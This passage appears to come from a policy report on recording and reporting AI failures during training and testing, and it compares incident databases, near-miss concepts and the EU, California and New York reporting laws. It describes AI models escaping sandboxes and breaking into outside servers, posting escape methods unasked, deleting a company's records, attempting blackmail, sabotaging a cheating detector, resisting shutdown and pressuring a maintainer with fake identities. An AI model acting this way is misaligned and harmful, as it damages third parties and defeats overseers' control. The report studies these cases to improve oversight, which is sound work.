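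| Anthropic's break-ins | Incident | Rights, reputational |
| Hugging Face breach | Incident | Economic or property, reputational |

The right-hand column has the same problem as the OECD's form. According to the explanations for the first four entries, no harm had happened, yet each entry lists at least one type of harm. A search of AIM for psychological harm could return the blackmail test, in which the only person threatened was fictional. The entry for Anthropic's break-ins, in which a model deleted a real company's records, lacks the label for economic or property harm, even though its explanation relies on harm to property.

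AIM can also label a near miss as an incident. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who spotted the code and rejected it. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and found no evidence of real-world harm.

In *AI Models Exploit Security Vulnerabilities During Testing, Raising Safety Concerns* (2026), the OECD accepts that the attempt did no harm but calls it an incident because it was direct. This contradicts the OECD's own rule that a near miss is a hazard. The entry also covers break-ins at other companies, which would have justified the label, but the OECD's explanation does not rely on them. The OECD also does not argue, as one could, that the maintainer's wasted time and the deception were harms in themselves.

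### What makes the news

Publicity affects the number of entries as well as their labels. The Hugging Face breach appears in at least five entries. AIM created the first on July 21, 2026, the day OpenAI announced its involvement. The OECD's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Spurs US 'AI Kill Switch' Legislation* (2026), about a bill that cited the breach, appeared two days later. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) appeared on July 28. A fourth entry, the OECD's *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026), combines the breach with failures at Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot. The fifth, the OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), followed an investigation by the state of Alabama.

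The OECD warns that articles published more than four days after an event are likely to be recorded as a separate event. That may explain the later entries, but not the one about the bill, which appeared within two days. In that case, the matching step either missed the match or treated the bill as a new event. The number of AIM entries therefore partly reflects how long a story stayed in the news.

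The mining agent took longer to appear in AIM. Its developers described the failure in a technical paper in December 2025. AIM does not monitor such papers, and its entry dates from March 7, 2026, the day Axios covered this one.

Even heavy coverage can leave a failure out if journalists are more interested in something else. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company restricted access to it. Anthropic's safety report described a test in which testers told an earlier version of the model to escape a sandbox and contact a researcher. The model did both, then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked.

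AIM's entry from that week, the OECD's *Anthropic AI Model Source Code Leak and Restricted Release* (2026), does not mention the test. It covers the model's hacking ability and an unrelated source code leak, and labels the risk of misuse a hazard. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1613* (2026), its editors did not create a record of the test until July 30, nearly four months later, and early coverage had mostly been about the model's cybersecurity skills. Anthropic also announced its break-ins on July 30. The editors do not connect the two, but by then news outlets were covering escapes from tests as a subject in their own right.

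The AIID record covers only the public posts. It leaves out the escape and the message to the researcher because the testers had requested both. It lists Anthropic and the field of cybersecurity as the harmed parties, so AIID can evidently count a developer's exposure of its own security methods as harm.

Developers decide much of what journalists can cover. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders kept quiet about another incident while they dealt with the consequences of the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI said it had treated misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) largely as a research question, to be discussed in research publications. It now says it is "past time" for a process to disclose cases where models escape tests and enter other organisations' networks. Such a process would help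 with break-ins, but cheating by a model that stayed in its sandbox would still go undisclosed until a research paper described it.

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025), a study of 499 incidents, suggests that failures of design and development may be underreported partly because companies have neither an incentive nor a duty to publish problems they find in testing. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) says that the AI Incident Database (AIID) contains too many attention-grabbing events because it depends on journalists and reflects their habits.

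### Counts by timing and outcome

Only 22 of the 988 AIID incidents with MIT timing codes happened before deployment. AIID's numbering has since passed 1,600, so the 988 may not include the break-ins of 2026. But even 30 more incidents from testing would bring the total to only 52, or about 3% of 1,600.

Li and colleagues looked for the causes of 499 incidents and often found more than one. They counted 301 problems in how people used the systems, 118 in development and evaluation, 112 in design and nine in release. Many faults evidently enter a system before release but become incidents only when the system harms somebody, so a low count of early incidents does not mean that few problems begin in development. The MIT codes record when the event happened. If a loophole in training led a product to cheat its customers a year later, the codes would not show that the problem began in training.

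CSET's early coding of the AI Incident Database (AIID) is one of the few sources that separate near misses from harm. Of 100 incidents on AIID's page for those codes, 41 caused harm, 15 were near misses and 44 were unclear. Near misses were therefore 27% of the 56 incidents that the annotators could classify. That share is quite high for a database known mainly for harm, and it is consistent with AIID's policy of accepting near harm.

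The 44 unclear cases may matter more. The annotators often could not tell from public reports whether anyone was harmed, and a separate category for near misses would face the same difficulty. Li and colleagues dealt with it by assuming the worst. In one of their cases, a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down. They did not know whether this was the right decision, so they coded the incident as if the decision was wrong and had seriously harmed the owner. The same method would record many possible near misses as harmful incidents.

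CSET later coded more than 200 incidents in greater detail, but Hoffmann notes that this sample was not random and did not represent AIID at the time. The sample is therefore not a sound basis for estimating how common each kind of failure is in AIID, let alone in the world.

### Why the totals do not give a failure rate

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* separates three things that a raw count mixes together: how much people use AI, how often that use causes harm, and how likely anybody is to report it. The same reasoning applies to training and testing. Roughly,

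recorded failures = number of runs × share of runs that fail × share of failures that become public

The 22 early incidents could come from 22 failures that all became public, or from 22,000 failures of which one in a thousand did. Readers can't tell which from the database, because it includes only the failures that became public.

The framework's usual remedy is to study trends. If the same share of failures becomes public each year, a doubling of the count means that failures doubled. But that share changed suddenly in July 2026, when OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its old test runs. The search led to several new AIID records of break-ins, at least one of which dated from January.

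Under the framework, researchers should give no estimate when the plausible range for a figure spans more than two orders of magnitude. That seems right for failures in training. A better estimate would require the number of runs as well as the number of failures, and only developers have those numbers. Anthropic's review is a rare case in which a developer reported both how many test runs it searched and how many incidents it found, but those figures cover only one company and one kind of failure.

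### Registries that accept harmless failures

Some newer collections do not require harm. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a catalogue of 487 records about AI agents, covering events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. The catalogue accepts security tests, research demonstrations and near misses, and separates "realized harm" from demonstrations of what could happen. Each record has a permanent number, which AIID does not give to issues.

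An event still needs a public source with a supporting quotation, and it must involve something specific to agents, such as tool use. The mining agent should qualify because it used tools during training and its developers published an account. The flipped-sign model probably would not, because it only wrote text. A failure recorded only in a company's logs cannot qualify.

The registry's contents are less encouraging for anyone looking for training failures:

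| How the event became public | Records | With real harm | Without real harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 | 18 |
| Safety failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 | 5 |
| Responsible disclosure of a security flaw | 199 | 2 | 197 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 83 |

Most of the records (303) involve no real harm, but 280 of those come from security disclosures and research demonstrations. Only five are harmless failures without an attacker, theOP category closest to the mining agent. Some of the research demonstrations may also concern unreleased models. Still, the imbalance suggests that accepting harmless events is not enough to get failures like the mining agent's recorded. Developers have no established habit of publishing odd behaviour in a training run, as security researchers do with flaws.

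One research website was the first source for 75 of the 336 records in the registry's main analysis. Kumar and colleagues warn that their counts depend on who publishes and cannot be used to estimate how often agents fail. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives it an interest in how the registry selects and classifies events.

The registry's sources included vulnerability databases such as CVE, which also accept flaws that have caused no harm. But their entries describe weaknesses in software, not the behaviour of a model. If an agent escaped a sandbox through a flaw in a widely used program, the flaw could get a CVE number, but the list would have no obvious place for the agent's use of it to escape. AIM's entry on o3 contains both kinds of finding. A researcher found a flaw in Linux with o3's help, and it is listed as CVE-2025-37899, where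 Linux maintainers can look it up. The model's tendency to rewrite the script meant to shut it down has no CVE number, because it isn't a flaw in a particular piece of software.

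## What a near miss is, and whether a training failure can be one

Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have collected reports of harmless failures for decades, usually as "near misses". Sidhu and colleagues point out that no comparable system is in wide use for AI. Near-miss reporting developed around events like two aircraft almost colliding. A model that cheats on a coding exercise in an isolated environment may have little in common with such events, so borrowing the idea may not be an easy way to record failures in training and testing.

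### How safety engineers use the term

Engineers often describe an accident as a sequence in which something goes wrong, further failures make it worse, and the last one causes injury or damage. The National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004) suggests that a near miss is an almost complete sequence, which would have ended in an accident "if one other event had occurred". For example, if a lorry driver falls asleep and drifts into an empty oncoming lane, the only missing event is the arrival of another car.

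Gnoni and Saleh (2017), in *Near-miss management systems and observability-in-depth*, define an accident precursor as any accident sequence that stops early and a near miss as one that stops close to the end, and they accept that the line between the two is partly subjective. They also describe "accident pathogens", which are hidden faults that have no effect until something else goes wrong, such as a broken emergency generator at a nuclear plant. The open internet connection in Anthropic's cyber tests was a pathogen in this sense.

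Engineers use "precursor" broadly enough to include near misses. For AI, it is more useful to keep the word for failures that put nobody at risk at the time.

Aviation has the most practical test for closeness. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the rules for accident investigation in a document called Annex 13. It defines a serious incident as one whose circumstances indicate "a high probability of an accident". According to a note in the annex, which Godley (2020) reproduces, an accident and a serious incident differ only in the result. Desjardin, in *Identification of serious incidents*, sets out how investigators should judge the probability:

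1. They consider whether the event could credibly have escalated into an accident. If it could not, it is an ordinary incident.
2. They look at the defences that remained. If several defences would all have had to fail, the event is still an ordinary incident. If few or none remained, or only luck prevented the accident, it is a serious one.

Hong Kong's air accident investigators, the AAIA, add that one should count only the defences that worked and any still in place behind them. Defences include crew training, air traffic control, alarms and backup systems.

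### Whether the event was on a path to harm

The false police tip was clearly on a path to harm, since little more than a spam label kept it from reaching a detective. The blackmail test involved no real engineer who could be threatened, so it was not on such a path.

An agent that tries to leave its sandbox and fails is harder to judge, because it may have been one step or many from reaching the real people outside. Suppose three independent barriers separate an agent from the public internet, and each fails once in a hundred attempts. One attempt in a million then gets past all three. Once two have failed, the chance of getting out is one in a hundred, and most people would call an attempt stopped by the last barrier a near miss.

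These figures understate the risk from AI agents. A training run can contain a million attempts, so a one-in-a-million escape might well happen. Agents, unlike engine fires, also look for ways around whatever stops them, so the barriers are not really independent. OpenAI's agents, for example, regained internet access within days of losing it.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines a hazard as a condition of the system. The hazard becomes a "situation" once the system is exposed to an outside environment, and only then can it lead to a near miss or a harm event. Under these definitions, a contained test failure is evidence of a hazard but cannot be a near miss. The paper's own introduction blurs this distinction by including models' demonstrated ability to blackmail in a list of "high-profile cases of harm".

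### What stopped it

In *AI Incidents*, a CSET brief, Dixon and Frase (2025) define a near miss as an event in which harm nearly occurred but "was avoided by chance or was intercepted". They use "AI incident" for both near misses and events that cause harm, and would require companies to report both. They reject the OECD's classification of near misses as hazards. They consider a hazard an unsafe condition and a near miss an event, so they would let companies report hazards voluntarily.

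Their definition does not specify who or what must do the intercepting. If an agent tries to attack a real company and its sandbox intercepts the attempt by blocking the connection, the attempt could be a reportable near miss. The AI Incident Database would normally exclude the same attempt because a built-in safeguard worked.

Aviation's method gives a more useful answer because it considers which defences remained. An agent's blocked attempt to reach the internet was close to an accident if the sandbox was the only barrier, but an ordinary incident if two more firewalls stood behind it. Others could check this only if the developer disclosed how it had arranged its defences. Judging how close an event came to an accident causes problems even in aviation. An ICAO working paper notes that countries decide for themselves what counts as a "high probability" of an accident, and that they seem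 to investigate too few serious incidents as a result.

Behaviour that testers ask for is not an accident, just as a crash test is not a car crash in the ordinary sense. But models sometimes go beyond the request. Testers told Claude Mythos Preview to escape its sandbox, for example, and it also posted its method online, which they had not asked it to do. The AI Incident Database recorded the posts but not the escape. One clause of California's SB 53 makes a similar distinction, covering a model that deceives its developer only when this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the deception.

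The blackmail test falls between these cases. Nobody told the model to blackmail anyone, but it had few other options. It is fair to treat the result as evidence about the model, but not to call it an accident. The mining agent's case is much simpler, because nobody was trying to provoke misbehavior.

### What a record would teach

The usual argument for recording near misses is that they share many causes with accidents and are far more common. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. They also cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm, 18% did minor or temporary harm, and fewer than 1% did major harm. A hospital that studied only the incidents with major harm would therefore ignore nearly all the incidents it could learn from.

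Gnoni and Saleh cite the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia as examples of what happens when organisations fail to learn from such evidence. Investigators found that both accidents had repeated precursors whose danger NASA's procedures had not revealed. The Hugging Face breach had a similar history, since the OpenAI staff who dealt with the problem in July did not know the significance of what colleagues had noticed in May. If a record had reached them, they might have acted differently.

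Leveson writes that there are always warning signs before a major accident, but that people often see them as noise until the accident happens. In May, the notes on OpenAI's server may have looked like one oddity among hundreds. A near-miss system therefore needs people to sort and investigate reports as well as collect them. Gnoni and Saleh describe a typical sequence in which staff report an event, set its priority, look for the root cause and then check that the remedy worked.

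What a training failure can teach also depends on whether it has the same causes as a failure after release. The causes are closely linked for OpenAI's agents, which used real tools on a real network, and less so for the blackmail test, which used an artificial dilemma. The flipped-sign case differs from both because its lessons are for the engineers who write the training code.

Developers can also object that testing is meant to find failures. This is a good argument against treating test results as incidents, but it does not apply when the test itself breaks down. A biology laboratory may grow a dangerous microbe as part of an experiment, but a spill would still be an incident.

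### Sorting the thirteen cases

"Near miss" describes how close an event came to causing harm, "precursor" describes what it suggests about the future, and "contained test failure" describes where its effects stopped. A contained failure is often also a precursor.

| Case | Best description | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped sign | Contained failure | A coding error whose results reached only staff and paid raters |
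| Coding cheat | Contained failure and precursor | The model stayed in the laboratory, but the loopholes were real |
| Blackmail test | Contained failure and weak precursor | No real target, and few alternatives for the model |
| Mining agent | Probably a near miss | A real channel to an outside address, and alarms that did not immediately end the behaviour |
| Police tip | Near miss | Only the spam label kept it from investigators |
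| Visa applications | Near miss | Reviewers found them before officials had processed them |
| Epoch probe | Near miss, if the attempts came close | A real target that lost no private data |
| Hugging Face breach | Harm, after earlier warnings | Agents broke into real servers |
| Anthropic's four cyber tests | Harm | Models broke into outsiders' systems |
| Uber crash | Harm | A woman died |

The mining agent is the least certain of these cases. It took some computing time from its developers, so it was a near miss only for outsiders. There was a credible route to a worse outcome by aviation's test, because the agent could have attacked machines elsewhere or an intruder could have used the channel it opened. Few defences seem to have remained, since the firewall's alarms did not stop the agent at once.

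Six of the thirteen cases involved clear harm to outsiders. A near-miss category would add at most four more, and only one of those, the mining agent, came from a training run. The category would still leave out the flipped sign, the coding cheat and the blackmail test. Someone could broaden the term to include them, but then calling something a near miss would no longer mean there was danger at the time.

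### What triggers a report in other industries

A regulator can require a report of an event without calling it a near miss. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, argues that the best systems use clear lists of triggers, many of which involve no harm. Ortega thinks the OECD's phrase "could plausibly lead to" leaves too much to judgement. For example, if an AI company learns that someone will use its model to strengthen a cyberattack on a water treatment plant, staff who can't consult an expert on water systems may not know whether serious harm is plausible.

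American aviation rules avoid this problem. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* requires operators to notify investigators immediately of a fire in flight, a flight control failure, or the loss of more than half of a cockpit's displays, among other events. Operators do not have to estimate how close the aircraft came to crashing. The rules do not exempt test flights, so a fire aboard a flying prototype is reportable. They do not cover a simulated crash, because no aircraft is in operation.

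Nuclear rules require reports of events even further removed from harm. According to Ortega, a Connecticut plant had to report in 2024 that a secondary containment facility had been out of action for eight hours. The facility helps keep radioactive material in after a meltdown, but there was no sign that one was coming.

The biology rules are the closest match for AI training because they apply to research. According to Ortega, laboratories doing genetic engineering under the rules of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) must report within 24 hours if an organism escapes containment, even if no one came close to getting ill.

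| Rules | What triggers a report without harm | Whether they reach research or testing |
|---|---|---|
| ICAO Annex 13 | A high probability of an accident | Test flights, but not simulators |
| US aircraft rules | A listed failure, such as a fire in flight | Test flights, but not simulators |
| US nuclear power rules | The loss or emergency use of listed safety systems | Written for power plants |
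| NIH genetic engineering rules | An organism escapes containment | Written for research laboratories |
| California's rules for self-driving cars | A test driver takes over after a system failure, or a test car brakes hard | Tests on public roads |

Other fields use harmless events in different ways. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) notes that Basel II, an international framework for banks, treats near misses as data for managing operational risk. It also cites the World Health Organization's rules, which require notification of even a single case of smallpox. The paper proposes a similar short list of events for AI, including a developer's loss of control over a model.

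A rule modelled on the NIH's would work well for some AI failures. The mining agent's channel to an outside address would count as an escape from containment, and so would the internet access that OpenAI's agents gained by May 26. If a report had been due within 24 hours of discovering that access, the deadline would have passed weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The coding cheat and the blackmail test would not count, because nothing escaped in either case.

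Lists have weaknesses too, and companies can exploit a badly drafted one. Wei and Heim describe US state laws that excused companies from reporting the theft of encrypted data. Companies then did not report thefts even when the thieves had also taken the key. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. A list can also omit a failure that nobody anticipated, a particular risk with systems that behave in new ways.

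Ortega's proposal for AI tries to solve this by having each developer, in effect, write its own list. Before release, a developer would set out a structured argument that its model does not threaten national security. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would be an incident. Ortega concedes that developers would have a reason to make as few claims as possible, and suggests that a government agency could review the arguments. The proposal also doesn't specify how much evidence it takes to "weaken" a claim, so applying it would still require some of the judgement that Ortega criticises in the OECD's definition.

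Ortega's proposal applies only to models already released to the public, though it mentions that developers could write similar arguments for internal use. If a developer had stated before a training run that agents could not reach the internet, the first time an agent did so would be an incident, without any need to debate what harm might have followed.

Wei and Heim also focus on what happens after release. Their nine case studies are nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare, and most of the examples concern products or facilities in use. But they mention that the International Atomic Energy Agency has separate reporting systems for power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors. AI could similarly have a separate system for training and testing, with its own reporting triggers.

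### How many reports one training run would produce

The strongest practical objection is the volume of reports. Suppose a training run has a million episodes, each one attempt at a task, and an automatic monitor flags 0.1% of them as possible misbehaviour. That run would produce 1,000 reports. If a person needs 15 minutes to read each one, reading them all would take 250 hours, or more than six working weeks.

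The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), through which American pilots and other aviation staff report safety problems, has received more than two million reports since 1975, or roughly 42,000 a year. About 42 training runs like the one above would produce as many reports as the ASRS receives in a year. If reward hacking had taken hold in a run, half the episodes might be hacks, and that run alone could produce 500,000 reports.

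A threshold changes these numbers a lot. The percentages in this table, like the 0.1%, are invented only to show how each rule works.

| Rule | Assumption about the 1,000 flagged episodes | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Report everything | None | 1,000 |
| Severity: report only what could have done serious harm outside | 5% qualify | 50 |
| Barrier failure: report only when the model got past a safeguard | 1% qualify | 10 |
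| Novelty: report each new kind of behaviour once | There are 20 kinds, of which 15 are already on record | 5 |
| Barrier failure and novelty together | The ten escapes used two new routes | 2 |

Each rule has a drawback. The severity rule requires someone to imagine the harm a contained failure might have done, which brings back the problem of plausibility. The novelty rule would reduce 500,000 reward hacks to one report, but it would also hide a rise in the rate of hacking from 1% to 50% unless developers had to include a count in the report and update it. The barrier-failure rule is the easiest to check from logs, but it leaves out anything a model does inside its sandbox, however alarming.

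California tried a broad reporting trigger for test vehicles and abandoned it. Until April 2026, the state required companies testing self-driving cars to report every year how often the cars left autonomous mode, which it called a disengagement. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the definition covered only failures of the technology and cases where safety required someone to take over. But the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes the old reports as including precautionary and routine interventions, which would make the trigger much broader in practice than its definition.

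California's Department of Motor Vehicles replaced its disengagement reports, concluding that they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Interested parties had asked for the change partly because the reports were a burden. Companies now report each time a test driver takes over because of a system failure. They must also report hard braking, which means that a test car slows by at least 3 metres per second, braking at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. Most such braking hurts nobody, but a computer can find every instance in the car's records.

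AI developers could set similar thresholds for blocked network connections or stolen passwords. Reporting only barrier failures would not be enough, because some tests have no barriers. The model that sent the false police tip and the one that reportedly filed the visa applications were both supposed to have access to live websites. Developers would need a second trigger for actions that nobody requested and that affected a third party. Together, the two triggers would cover the mining agent, the police tip, the visa applications, the Epoch probe and the break-ins.

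### Compulsory and voluntary reports

Dixon and Frase want the law to require companies to report near misses. Most existing near-miss systems are voluntary, according to Wei and Heim, and researchers agree that people who report their own near misses should not be punished. Compulsory reporting usually applies to severe harm. The two approaches can be combined, with compulsory reporting for a short list of events, namely escapes and effects on outsiders, and voluntary reporting for everything else. Dixon and Frase warn that reports of hazards and general risks could overwhelm a compulsory system.

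Reporting the coding cheat and the blackmail test would then depend on the voluntary channel, for which ASRS is the usual model. NASA runs ASRS, although the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates the airlines. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA generally cannot use them to punish anyone. NASA also runs a version for American railways, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined.

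Wei and Heim doubt that AI would do better than rail. AI companies compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share details of their models and training data. They also have almost no labour unions, which help run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes. Developers sometimes voluntarily disclose contained failures, as OpenAI did with the flipped sign, but they choose what to publish and when.

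## What reporting laws require before release

Reporting laws require companies to disclose certain events, whether or not they would choose to. According to Wei and Heim, only China and the European Union required incident reports for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since passed such laws too.

None of the European or American laws clearly covers a contained test failure. Lawyers disagree about whether any of them covered even the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers during a test. Most of these laws apply only when there is serious harm, and the EU's also has an exclusion for research and testing.

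### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The EU's reporting duties depend on the term *serious incident*, which Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), an incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four results:

- (a) death, or serious harm to a person's health
- (b) serious and irreversible disruption to the running of critical infrastructure
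- (c) a breach of EU legal obligations meant to protect fundamental rights
- (d) serious harm to property or the environment

These results are almost the same as those in the OECD's definition of a serious incident, but the Act has no category like the OECD's hazard. A close call is not a serious incident under the Act, and this alone excludes most contained test failures, including the blackmail test.

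The main duty to report is in Article 73, which applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or mark exams. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents*, the provider of a system on the EU market must report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. The report is due as soon as the provider establishes that the system caused the incident, or probably did, and no later than 15 days after the provider or the system's user becomes aware of it. If a school learns on June 1 that its exam-marking system has unlawfully discriminated against a pupil, the provider must report this by June 16 at the latest, even if the school takes a week to tell the provider.

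A provider must report a death within ten days, and a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement within two. It can send an incomplete report first if it does not yet know everything.

The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists early detection of risks as one aim of Article 73. But an authority learns of a fault through these reports only after it has seriously harmed somebody, so the warning is early only for people the fault hasn't yet harmed. DLA Piper says companies have criticised the definition of a serious incident because the Act leaves many of its terms vague or undefined. For instance, when Claude Opus 4.7 deleted a real company's records, the harm to property might have been serious or trivial, depending on what the records contained and whether the company had copies.

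TechStory reports that the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act provisionally agreed in May 2026, postponed several deadlines for high-risk systems to late 2027 and 2028. It did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models.

### The exclusion for research and testing

Article 2(8) excludes most testing from the Act by exempting research, testing and development of an AI system or model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. A failure in training is therefore exempt even if it causes serious harm, although other EU laws, such as those against computer crime, still apply.

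The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines this as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For high-risk systems, Article 60 requires the company to send a plan to the authorities and, generally, to get participants' informed consent. If a serious incident occurs, the company must report it under Article 73 and either fix the problem immediately or suspend the trial.

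This exception may not cover accidents. Anthropic had meant its four cyber tests to stay inside a simulation, so on a plain reading they were not real-world tests in the Act's sense. A company may therefore not have to report serious harm from a supposedly sealed test that reaches the internet, though it must report such harm from a planned trial with volunteers.

Internal use is less clearly exempt than testing. Under the Act, a company can put a system into service by supplying it for its own use in the EU. If a bank in Frankfurt builds a system to screen its own job applicants, it has put that system into service, and the exclusion no longer applies. But Article 73 mentions only systems placed on the market, so it is unclear whether the bank would have to report a serious incident. The Act is even less likely to apply to a laboratory in California that uses an unreleased model to write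 its own code.

### The duty on the largest models

OpenAI and Anthropic are more likely to fall under Article 55, which applies to general-purpose models with *systemic risk*. The Act presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the duty to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible remedies. The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover these models (European Commission, 2025), so the Commission has published a separate template for these reports.

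The duty has applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could enforce it only from August 2, 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the duty begins once a company has placed a model on the market. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes that precede its articles, refers to serious incidents caused by a model's "development or use". This wording might support applying the duty to a failure during further training of a model already on the market. It gives weaker support for covering a model that has never been released, because a recital cannot create a duty that the articles leave out.

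Companies voluntarily sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose models to show how they will comply with the Act, and OpenAI signed it in 2025. The code's deadlines mostly follow Article 73, but it also gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention.

The Code also uses the term "near miss", which the Act does not. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, finds it in three places:

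- Measure 1.3 requires a company to reassess its whole safety framework if serious incidents or near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable.
- Measure 2.1 includes near misses in the information a company uses to identify systemic risks.
- Measure 7.6 makes them a reason to update the report on a model's safety.

A signatory does not have to report each near miss. But it sends its model reports to the AI Office, so the regulator could learn indirectly of a near miss that changes one of them. This is probably the best chance under the EU rules of a contained test failure reaching the regulator, though the company would first have to decide that the failure was a near miss and that it changed the assessment of risk.

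### California's four kinds of critical safety incident

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to developers of *frontier models*, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a *critical safety incident*, and the law lists four kinds:

1. Somebody accesses, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
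2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model could do this, for example, by carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or by evading its developer's control.

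The first three kinds require actual harm. Late amendments added this requirement to some of them, according to a September 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly. The theft of a frontier model's weights would therefore not fall under the first kind if it hurt nobody.

SB 53 has no general exclusion for unreleased models, and it requires a developer to report whether an incident involved internal use of a model. The OECD's form has no field for this. The developer must file the report within 15 days of discovering the incident, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

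Only the fourth kind can cover a harmless failure, and whether it does depends heavily on why the model misbehaved. Anthropic's researchers had set up a task to see whether the coding-cheat model would sabotage a tool for detecting cheating, so its sabotage falls under the exclusion for evaluations. The exclusion would not apply if engineers had asked a frontier model to improve the same tool as part of their ordinary work, and it had secretly weakened the tool and told them it was fixed. The developer would have to report being deceived in this way if the deception also demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk.

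The exclusion has a good purpose. Without it, a company would have to file a report whenever a test for deception found any. But a model that deceives in such a test may be as dangerous as one that deceives elsewhere, and these tests will often produce the clearest evidence of deception.

Some of that evidence can also reach the state through risk summaries. Large frontier developers must send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, according to the agency's page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. These summaries describe risks rather than individual events, so a developer could report a model's tendency to deceive without listing each time it happened. They also depend on what the developer chose to assess.

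### New York's wider definition

New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a broader term, *safety incident*. It covered actual critical harm and also four kinds of event that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of such harm:

- a frontier model autonomously doing something other than what a user had requested
- theft or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them
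- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls
- unauthorised use of a model

The wording closely followed SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed in September 2024. An incident could qualify even if nobody was hurt and the model deceived no one, but the developer needed evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, so cheating on a coding test would not normally have qualified.

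Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. The final text adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident but gives developers 72 hours to report instead of 15 days. The Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 also uses California's definition, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

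The change matters most when a model did something nobody requested but did not clearly deceive its developer. The table assumes that every model is large enough for each law to apply and that each law covers every developer.

| Case | EU AI Act | SB 53 and the final RAISE Act | RAISE Act as first passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding cheat | No, because it caused no serious harm | No, because researchers had designed the sabotage test | Doubtful, because the model existed only for an experiment |
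| Blackmail test | No, because the victim was fictional | No, because the model did not deceive its developer | Doubtful, because the test is weak evidence of risk |
| Mining agent | No, because it was in training and did no serious harm | Probably not, because there is little evidence of deception | Possibly, as unrequested behaviour that got past controls |
| Name mix-up | Doubtful, because the model was in testing | Probably not, because it attacked a stranger and did not deceive Anthropic | Possibly, as an unrequested attack on a real company |
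| Police tip | No, although the model was already on the market | No | Unlikely, because one false tip shows little risk of critical harm |
| Hugging Face breach | Disputed | No, according to California officials | Probably |

### California's response to the Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI linked the attack to its own tests on July 20, 2026. If SB 53 had applied from that day, OpenAI would have had until August 4 to report.

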